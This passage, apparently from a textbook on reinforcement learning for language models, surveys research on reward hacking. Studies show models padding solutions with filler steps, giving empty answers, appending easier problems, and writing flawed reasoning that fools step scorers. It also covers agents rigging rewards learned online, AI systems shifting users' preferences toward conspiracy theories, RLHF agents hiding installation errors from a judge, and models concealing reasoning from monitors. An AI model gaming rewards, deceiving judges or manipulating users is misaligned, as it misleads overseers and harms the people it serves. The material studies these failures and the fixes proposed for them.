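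Karnofsky considers this outcome possible but noticeably less likely than the one that process-based supervision addresses, in which training directly rewards an AI for pursuing unintended results. No experiment settles the disagreement. The agent that unlearned its camera-blocking habit shows that myopic training can remove an existing long plan. But that agent carried out its plan during training, where the individual steps earned less approval than the alternatives. If a model behaved well in every audit and acted on its plan only after training, none of its training steps would lose approval, so MONA would have nothing to correct.

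## How do models exploit rewards for individual reasoning steps?

Rewarding steps for how good they look, as MONA does, requires somebody to judge every step. Language models write far more steps during training than people could read, so developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to score them. Many developers then use ordinary training, which rewards the model for the sum of its step scores. Models trained this way have learned several ways to earn high scores without solving the problem.

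### How a process reward model learns to score

A process reward model takes a question and a partial solution and scores the latest step. It learns from steps labeled "correct" or "incorrect". PRM800K, the most widely used dataset of such labels, has 800,000 human labels but covers only 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025, *ScalePRM*).

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that takes fewer resources. A language model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. This test is lenient, because an error that the model recovers from 5% of the time still has a 34% chance of counting as correct. A step that adds nothing also counts as correct whenever one of the eight attempts succeeds.

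The score is history-dependent because whether a step is correct depends on what came before it. For example, "So x = 4" is correct after "2x = 8" but wrong after "2x = 6". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one version of the reward for step t as log q(zₜ is correct | x, z₁, …, zₜ), where x is the problem, the z's are the steps so far, and q is a model's estimate of the probability. The model in training writes those steps, so it writes most of the history that determines its reward.

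Early work on step-by-step supervision used mathematics. In 2022 Uesato, Kushman and colleagues studied feedback on steps and on final answers for word problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) built on that work. OpenAI generated many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick the best. A reward model trained on steps picked correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers, and the difference grew with the number of solutions. OpenAI also hoped the method would improve safety, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse.

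In that test, though, the reward model only chose among finished solutions. The model that wrote them had no chance to learn what the reward model scores highly, as it would during reinforcement learning.

### Why the way scores are combined matters

Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, with an error in the third. The model could add three filler steps, such as "Let us look at the problem again", which contain no error and score 0.9 each. It could also write one filler step and stop.

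| How the scores combine | Original solution | With three filler steps at the end | One filler step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.9 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Last step's score | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

Filler more than doubles the sum and leaves the minimum unchanged. But every rule except the sum gives a higher score to one empty remark than to the flawed attempt. A fully correct solution might score even higher, but a model that can't yet solve the problem can't produce one.

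### Padding a solution with extra steps

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on a reward for correct answers plus the sum of its step scores. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. One such answer had a return of 146.42, although no step can score more than 1. In the main experiments, a correct answer added 5 to the reward, so six filler steps scoring 0.9 each added more than a correct answer did.

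They tried two ways of limiting the total. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and turns any positive result into 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the three original steps earn 0, 0 and −0.3, and filler earns nothing.

The second, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets no step reward because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. The differences cancel when added up, much as in potential-based shaping, so the total is always the first step's score, and the step rewards from any later step onwards (except the last) add up to that step's own score. Delta therefore gives the step scores a horizon of one step, while every step still gets credit for the final answer.

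| Reward | Accuracy on MATH problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers plus summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers plus Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers plus both | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy got much worse after that. The limits clearly prevented the damage, but even with them, the step scores improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone.

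Averaging the scores can also encourage padding. One reward that Rahman and colleagues tested was 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y, where n is the number of steps, k is the number that the judge marks correct, and y is 1 if the judge accepts the whole solution and 0 if not. Suppose the judge rejects a solution and marks 2 of its 19 steps wrong. The reward is 0.4 × 17/19, or about 0.36. If the model splits the correct steps to bring the total to 39, the reward rises to 0.4 × 37/39, or about 0.38.

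Training rescales the rewards, as with the stage scores in Lean4AgenticRL, so if the judge gives all 16 attempts at a problem the same verdict, small differences in k/n determine which ones training reinforces. For one problem, the model used 19 steps early in training and 39 later, when it spread simple additions over several steps. This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

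### Crediting only the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute another hack to summing the step rewards. Their process reward model gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that carried it out, where errors occur. Summing made planning steps more likely and flawed solving steps less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

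They propose a min-form rule. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and every later step gets zero. The table applies both rules to the padded solution.

| Step | Score | Credit under summing | Credit under the min-form rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 (error) | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 (filler) | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 |
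| 5 (filler) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 6 (filler) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Summing the scores gives the error more credit than any of the filler, because so much filler follows it. Filler adds nothing under the min-form rule. In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, then sum as usual. With their settings, adding the filler raises the example's total only from 0.202 to 0.204.

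They trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 maths problems. When they summed the rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The table shows the best results without summing for the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Reward | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 48.3% |
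| Step scores only, min-form rule | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of runs rewarded only for correct answers. Nearly all of the combined reward's lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where its model scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%, so the lead is less reliable than it looks. On the other four benchmarks, the three models' averages are within one point of each other. However, the combined reward also came first with the other two starting models, by 2 to 3 points.

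### Collapsing a solution into one step, or none

The min-form rule delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. With step scores alone, accuracy dropped sharply at training step 270 while the process reward kept rising. The model had started to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A process reward model scores each reasoning step from the text before it, so the score can't reflect that nothing will follow, and a solution that stops before making a claim contains no errors.

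Cheng and colleagues also saw a model put its whole solution into one step. They traced this to the baseline, an average that training subtracts from the reward to see which attempts did better than usual. Their first version subtracted the baseline once per step, so solutions with more steps lost more reward.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar problem in a reward that gives each step c/K, where K is the number of steps and c is 1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one. The models learned to put whole solutions into one step. Every fully correct solution earns a total of 1, but training subtracts from each step's reward the average over all the steps in all the attempts. Suppose there are two correct solutions, one with ten steps worth 0.1 each and one with a single step worth 1. The average over the eleven steps is about 0.18, so after the subtraction the long solution has a total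 of −0.82 and the short one has +0.82.

Despite these failures, a judge of steps can still be useful for training. Rahman and colleagues rewarded only the final verdict of a judge that first explains and marks every step, and got 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% from training on the true answers. However, they had to enforce a strict answer format. Without it, models appended an unrelated problem that they could solve, the judge gave full marks for that one, and accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero.

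### Elaborate errors and empty answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They used only process rewards and ran the training with two different process reward models.

| | Skywork scorer | Qwen scorer |
|---|---|---|
| What a step's score estimates | The chance of reaching the right answer | Whether the step is correct |
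| Reward for the whole solution | Last step's score | Minimum |
| Reward after training | Above 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | Peaked at 3–4% | 0% |
| What the model wrote | Elaborate but flawed reasoning | One opening sentence |

The paper's headline result, rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, seems to combine the two runs. With the Qwen scorer, the model eventually answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so its minimum score is perfect.

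The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the problems were probably too hard for this model under any reward. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained the same model on correct answers to easier problems, and it still scored 0% on AIME. The rise in reward is more informative, because the answers showed no comparable improvement.

Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the Skywork scorer was rewarding. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, and the paper attributes that share to style. The remaining 57% doesn't necessarily reflect good reasoning, because some of it may come from confident wrong claims, which are still wrong when rephrased.

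Testing the scorers beforehand would not have revealed this. Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed both scorers' results by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They found strings that raised the small Skywork scorer's average from 0.24 to 0.95, but none that worked on the Qwen scorer. Yet the Qwen scorer was the one that gave a perfect reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

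### When does a hack deceive the judge?

Deception requires a false belief, and the nearest equivalent in a process reward model is a score that is wrong about what it is supposed to estimate. By that standard, much padding isn't deceptive. If a model writes "2 + 2 = 4" fifty times, the process reward model can accurately score each step as correct, and the designer's mistake is to add up the scores.

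Whether the opening sentence "let's solve this problem" is deceptive depends on what the score measures. If the score estimates whether the text contains errors, a perfect score is accurate, but if it estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, a high score is false when the solution stops after that sentence.

Elaborate but wrong reasoning is a clearer case of deception, because the judge rates a failing solution as likely to succeed. Appending an easier problem is too, because the judge accepts an answer to a problem the model wasn't given. Neither requires the model to plan to mislead anyone, since training reinforces whatever raises the score.

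### What a judge of visible reasoning cannot reach

A reward for reasoning steps covers only the steps that a model writes down. Developers also monitor this written reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes such monitoring as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. Penalising bad intentions in written reasoning can teach a model to hide them while it keeps misbehaving.

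Recent models also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In tests the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved ones that would take a student about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

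OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text more accurately tend to reason better without writing out their steps, as do models with certain changes to their architecture. The paper predicts that monitoring models through their written reasoning will get harder as they become more capable. A model that has already found the answer could write whatever steps score well, and a judge of those steps would learn little about how the model found the answer.

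### Tying step rewards to correct answers

Clip and Delta limit how much a model can gain from step scores. Another approach withholds those gains when the answer is wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a run with separate rewards for good behaviour and for correct answers. At training step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The guide argues that changing the reward weights only moves the problem elsewhere, and recommends giving the behaviour rewards only when the answer is correct.

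*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines such a gate with a cap. It trains models to say which of two texts is better and explain why. If the output is in a valid format, a wrong choice earns 0 and a right choice earns 1 + λ × (process reward), where the process reward is 0 or 1 and λ is at most 1. With λ = 0.5, a right choice earns 1 or 1.5 depending on its explanation, while a wrong choice earns 0 however good its explanation is.

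The gate is only as reliable as the check on the answer. When a question has only two options, a model can guess, and Wang and colleagues found that 20 to 30% of correct choices came with flawed explanations. The check can fail even in mathematics. In a run where Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, the answer checker accepted long, repetitive solutions as correct, and the run collapsed within five training steps after they appeared.

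This gate also gives no guidance on problems that a model never solves. VeriGate instead uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails. If any succeed, only the correctness of the answer counts. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, for the small Qwen2.5 model.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores | 14.2% |
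| Product of step scores, with the gate | 39.6% |
| VeriGate | 41.6% |

VeriGate also compares individual steps across attempts instead of multiplying their scores. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 43.6% over six benchmarks with VeriGate, up from 42.0% when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

The gate helps, but it relies on the process reward model where that model is least reliable. Before training, the small model failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in one training set and 83% in a harder one. Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores match correctness less well on harder problems. A model can therefore still gain reward by fooling the process reward model on problems where every attempt fails.

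Checking solutions with a second scorer can reveal some of this exploitation. On hard problems, solutions from training on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 with the scorer used in training but only 0.03 with another. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Fewer than 2% of the answers were correct with either training method, so VeriGate's solutions scored higher with the second scorer without being correct more often.

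Designers can also phase out step rewards during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos. With a constant weight on these rewards, the agent kept gathering evidence without delivering a result, and 44.1% of runs hit the limit, compared with 0.3% with outcome rewards alone. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the hacking. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone, and improved more on a fourth.

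Formal checks could replace the judge's opinion of each step. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, so persuasive wording can't get an error accepted. But it doesn't test whether a step is useful. A model could prove 1 + 1 = 2 repeatedly to raise a reward that sums the step scores, or stop after one valid line to get a perfect score when the reward is the lowest step score. The designer also has to require a proof of the final result and check that the formal statement matches the original problem, or the model could earn the reward by proving something easier.

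## What happens when the reward is learned from people as the agent acts?

Developers usually finish training a process reward model before using it to reward another model. But an agent can also learn what to aim for while it acts, from people's answers and corrections. The events of the episode then determine which reward function applies, which is another way the agent's reward can depend on history. If the agent can affect what people tell it, it may gain by steering them towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

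Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent can do this. They mention a program that asks a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly, so the program gains by telling the user the password.

### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process as a rule P(R | h), which gives the probability that a candidate reward function R is the right one after h, the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. R(h) is the total reward that R gives to that history. The agent maximises the expected value of Σ P(R | h) × R(h), summed over all candidates. It can raise this value by scoring well on the likely candidates, or by producing a history that makes a candidate that gives high rewards likely.

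The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Rewards come more easily to bankers in this example, so banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The table shows the child's expected reward under three beliefs about the parents.

| What the child believes | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
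| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function the agent expects to learn. In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask, so the child learns nothing by asking.

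A process is uninfluenceable if the environment fixes the reward function and the history only provides evidence about it. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. In the first row, the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world, and the child can discover it by asking either of them.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced, as in the second row. Whichever parent the child asks, each career has an even chance. But in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", neither career is the right one until the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average rewards, and so the same best behaviour, if they can enlarge the set of possible environments and choose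 new reward functions. The new functions can be odd. In the child's case, if both parents would say "banker", the fixed reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to win. Before the flip, it can press a button that swaps the reward functions for the two sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The agent has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it presses the button, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will press it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

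If the learning process is riggable, an agent may choose one policy even though another is certain to do better by every candidate reward function. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career results, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child still asks her, because the reward is then 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Yet judged by either reward function alone, asking the father would have been better by 1. The paper proves that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

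### Asking what people would have said

The proposed fix is to make the reward function depend on a hypothetical history. Suppose somebody tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function a note in an envelope will describe in an hour. The agent can write the note itself. If the instruction is instead to follow the note that people *would have* written had they never switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own, because its note is no evidence of what they would have written.

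In general, the designer picks a default policy and defines the correct reward function as the one the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. The agent can still question people, but only to find out what would have happened. Bribing a parent to say "banker" doesn't help, provided that a bribed answer is uninformative under the agent's model of the world.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. Money is one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Collecting the money is worth 10 to a banker, collecting the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks somebody, the two careers are weighted equally. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one. The table shows the policies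 Q-learning found and their returns.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Return by its own reckoning | Return by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
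| Always the same, even odds | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer, but the banker's reward applies in full only once she has given it, so the agent makes a pointless trip to hear it. In the second, it can predict that either parent will say "doctor", so it avoids them both and takes the money while banking still counts for half.

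The third result depends on the designer's choice of default. Nothing in the example makes the mother a better judge than the father. If the default policy had been to ask him, the standard agent's true return would have been 5.2 instead of 2.45. The counterfactual repair stops the agent from choosing its own authority by having the designer choose one in advance, through the default policy.

The agent also needs probabilities for the possible environments, and a way to work out what the default policy would have led to in each. Somebody has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a program to apply them. And people can't keep the freedom to revise the learning process while the agent runs, since Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any such process would be riggable. (One form of current-reward-function optimisation does allow corrections, but gives the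 agent no reason to seek them.)

### When the person changes too

An uninfluenceable process keeps the agent from influencing the reward function, but the agent may still change what a person wants. Its designer then has to decide which of that person's preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some.

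A dynamic reward Markov decision process can model such cases. It has the usual states s and actions a, plus possible states of mind θ, which cover preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges the AI. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next state and the next state of mind together, so the AI's actions can change both.

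In their main example, an AI can show a user conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone turns him back. His two states of mind judge the AI's actions very differently:

| State of mind | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

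Suppose the AI's return is the sum of a person's ratings, each made in his state of mind at that step. Over three steps, leaving him alone yields 30. If the AI instead shows him conspiracy theories at every step, he rates the first showing −100, but it converts him and he rates the next two 100 each, for a total of 100. The AI therefore gets a higher return by converting him, although his original self would rate that plan at −300.

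### Whose judgement should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the next table shows the best policy under each in three examples. The first is the conspiracy case. In the second, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but if the AI encourages him to become one, he will hate it. In the third, clickbait pleases a user at first but destroys his trust in later recommendations.

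| Objective | Who judges each step | Conspiracy theories | Would-be poet | News or clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Clickbait at the last step only |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | News |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
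| Natural shifts | The person as he would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Myopic | The person now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait until he loses trust |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, but the AI may not alter how he changes | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
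| ParetoUD | Every version he could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

The real-time and final objectives reward the agent most directly for influencing the user. Under the final objective, converting the user earns more reward even in a one-step episode, because the converted user rates the conversion at 100 and the alternative is worth 10. Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time objective to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time, and the final objective to the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies.

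Judging the AI by the person's initial preferences removes its direct gain from changing them, but they may still change as a side effect. The AI encourages the would-be poet because he wants to write poetry, and the unhappiness that follows doesn't count. This objective can also lock people into their initial preferences. If the user starts out as a conspiracy theorist and happens to drop the belief, the AI does best by converting him again.

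The natural-shifts objective allows for changes that would have happened anyway. It resembles the counterfactual repair and has a similar gap. A reader who never saw clickbait would not have lost trust, so the AI keeps serving clickbait to a reader who has lost it. A privileged reward function works well if the designer picks the right version of the person, but it can still lead the AI to change the person, as with the poet.

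The last two objectives are instead too restrictive. Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI from changing how the person's preferences develop, which can leave it with little to do. ParetoUD permits a policy only if every version of the person that could arise rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. It then excludes any policy if some versions rate another permitted policy higher and none rate it lower. In the conspiracy case, only doing nothing meets these conditions. Both objectives also require defining what it means for the AI to do nothing, which is hard for a recommender that has to show users something.

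No formula based on the ratings alone can settle the choice. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that can nudge a tired woman to exercise. She objects to nudges while tired but wants them once she has energy, and her ratings are exactly the same as those in the conspiracy case. Choosing to have the AI nudge her but leave the other user alone therefore requires information beyond the ratings.

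Including the person's state of mind, or even the whole history, in the state doesn't help either, because the designer still has to choose an objective.

The real-time objective also adds up ratings from different states of mind as if they used the same scale. If the user's original self had rated conversion at −1,000, the AI would have needed a longer episode for conversion to increase its total reward. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples, so the examples show that these failures are possible but not how common they are.

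### How the horizon changes the incentive

If the AI converts the user, it gets −100 instead of 10 at the first step, a loss of 110, and then 90 more at each later step than it would have otherwise. With a horizon of H steps, converting the user gives more total reward when 90 × (H − 1) is more than 110, so from three steps onwards. If the gain were only 1 per step, this would be true from 112 steps onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two states of mind and an irreversible change between them. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, influencing the user scores higher under the real-time objective at any sufficiently long horizon.

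As with multi-step hacks, a longer horizon makes slower kinds of influence possible, but a short one doesn't remove influence that raises reward immediately. Clickbait is the best choice for a recommender with a one-step horizon, because only a longer horizon includes the later loss of trust. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Some influence increases total reward only at medium horizons, because it takes a few steps to make up for the reward lost at first, and the reward from it then declines.

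### Influence that people want

People often use an AI system because they want it to change them. A tutor or therapy chatbot that never affected what its users valued or believed would be a poor one. Suppose a student rates a maths lesson at 2 beforehand and 5 afterwards, and rates no lesson at 0 both times. ParetoUD permits the lesson because she prefers it to no lesson both before and after, but the constrained objective forbids it because it changes her preferences. If she rates it at −1 beforehand, ParetoUD forbids it too, no matter how highly she would rate it afterwards.

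Kanwal and Tran (*Constructive Alignment*, 2026) reply that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that ParetoUD would probably often recommend doing nothing. They would instead limit how far and how fast an AI may move a person's preferences, compared with a baseline. For an AI tutor, the baseline might be a human tutor. They also require that the person endorses the result at the end, and that the AI doesn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.

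The rule about factual errors could separate the conspiracy theorist from the woman who exercises, because it adds information that the ratings lack. The endorsement rule would not separate them, because the conspiracy theorist endorses his conversion. The limit on influence compares *average* preferences, so an AI could get around it by pushing a user to one political extreme or the other with equal probability. This could leave the average unchanged, much as the chess button left the odds at one half. Kanwal and Tran only sketch their proposal and report no experiments, and they leave open the baseline, the limits and the measure of distance.

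*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population whose values change. Designers must then also consider how people differ and influence one another.

### Do AI systems change what people want?

Recent trials suggest they do. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to an AI for 28 days. The table shows how many preferred to discuss personal issues with an AI.

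| Assigned conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The groups started at different levels, but the differences between them remained after the researchers adjusted for people's initial preferences.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports trials with 3,534 people that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking AI, people's desire to continue diverged from how much they enjoyed the conversations. The four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. An objective that counted continued use as satisfaction would reward this kind of change.

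Neither trial trained an AI to earn reward by changing people's preferences. The trials support the assumption that the AI's actions affect θ, but they don't test whether an AI would learn to exploit that effect during training.

Asking people for their judgement later sometimes helps. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions got more approval than average. In about 50 cases, users had sent personal messages that the AI drafted, and many regretted it immediately. In about 50 others, users had adopted false beliefs that the AI confirmed, such as conspiracy theories, and had often acted on them.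 Most of those users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret, so asking them later would not have revealed the problem.

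## Do judgements of whole trajectories lead models to deceive the judge?

Even a person whose preferences never change can reward an AI system for the wrong thing, because she may not know what it did. This is a risk in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning language models into chatbots. In basic RLHF, a person compares two trajectories, such as two conversations or two logs of an agent's work, and picks the one she thinks is better. A program fits a reward model to many of these choices, and the AI system trains to maximise the return that the reward model predicts. Some developers instead collect a rating or a thumbs-up for a conversation or a single reply.

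The usual theory assumes that the judge picks the first trajectory with probability σ(β(G₁ − G₂)). Here G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, β measures how consistently she chooses, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With β = 1, she picks a trajectory whose return is higher by 2 about 88% of the time. With enough comparisons, a program can work out from her choices how far apart any two returns are, and these differences are enough to find the best policy.

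### When the judge sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the judge sees everything. In its model, she sees observations, such as a log, and forms a belief about the trajectory that produced them. She then compares the returns she expects given that belief.

Let G be the true return of a trajectory, and G_obs the return the judge expects after seeing the trajectory's observations. Let J and J_obs be the averages of G and G_obs over a policy's trajectories. If each state always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs, so the trained policy maximises J_obs instead of J.

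The judge overestimates a trajectory when G_obs is higher than G, and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimate and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimate and a lower J.

For example, a PhD student overjustifies if they spend a whole meeting on last week's work and leave no time to discuss what to do next. The supervisor learns more about the work, but the meeting is less useful.

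The paper's main theorem compares a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J with one that is best by J but not by J_obs. The first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because J_obs equals J plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Since the first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, it must have a higher average overestimate (deceptive inflation), a lower average underestimate (overjustification) or both. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

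### Hiding an error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. A successful CUDA installation is worth 10. A failed one is worth −5, or −6 if the agent hides the failure by suppressing error messages, which the user dislikes more. The judge sees the log of the whole episode. Successes always appear in the log, so if CUDA doesn't appear there, the agent either stopped after the driver or hid a failure.

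Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the judge thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. She values a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2, and a log with a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the judged return by 2. The table also shows a case where installation has a 10% chance of success and the judge is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

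| Plan | True return, first case | Judged return, first case | True return, second case | Judged return, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. To prevent this, the judge would have to be more than 5/6 (83%) sure that silence means a hidden failure. The judge in the second case is that suspicious, and the agent no longer hides errors. But stopping after installing the driver, as the agent should, would look like a cover-up, so it attempts another installation that will probably fail, which is overjustification. When Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated judge's choices, the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at the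 suspicion level the theory predicts.

The judge already has the log of every step, so a longer log of the same kind wouldn't help her. She needs a record that the agent can't suppress, such as the host-computer records that BenchShield used. She would also judge correctly on average if she knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because she would then know what to infer when information was missing. But training keeps changing the policy she would need to know.

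### Correcting for what the judge believes

If the designer knows what the judge believes after each log, a program can search for true returns that would explain her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it found the best policy in three.

It failed in the first case above, where the agent still learned to hide errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the judge's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. Suppose she thinks both are equally likely. Her choices then fit the true values, 10 and 10, exactly as well as they fit 0 for an ordinary success and 20 for a success with errors suppressed. More comparisons by the same judge wouldn't help distinguish the two pairs, and if the program infers the second, it will train the agent to suppress errors.

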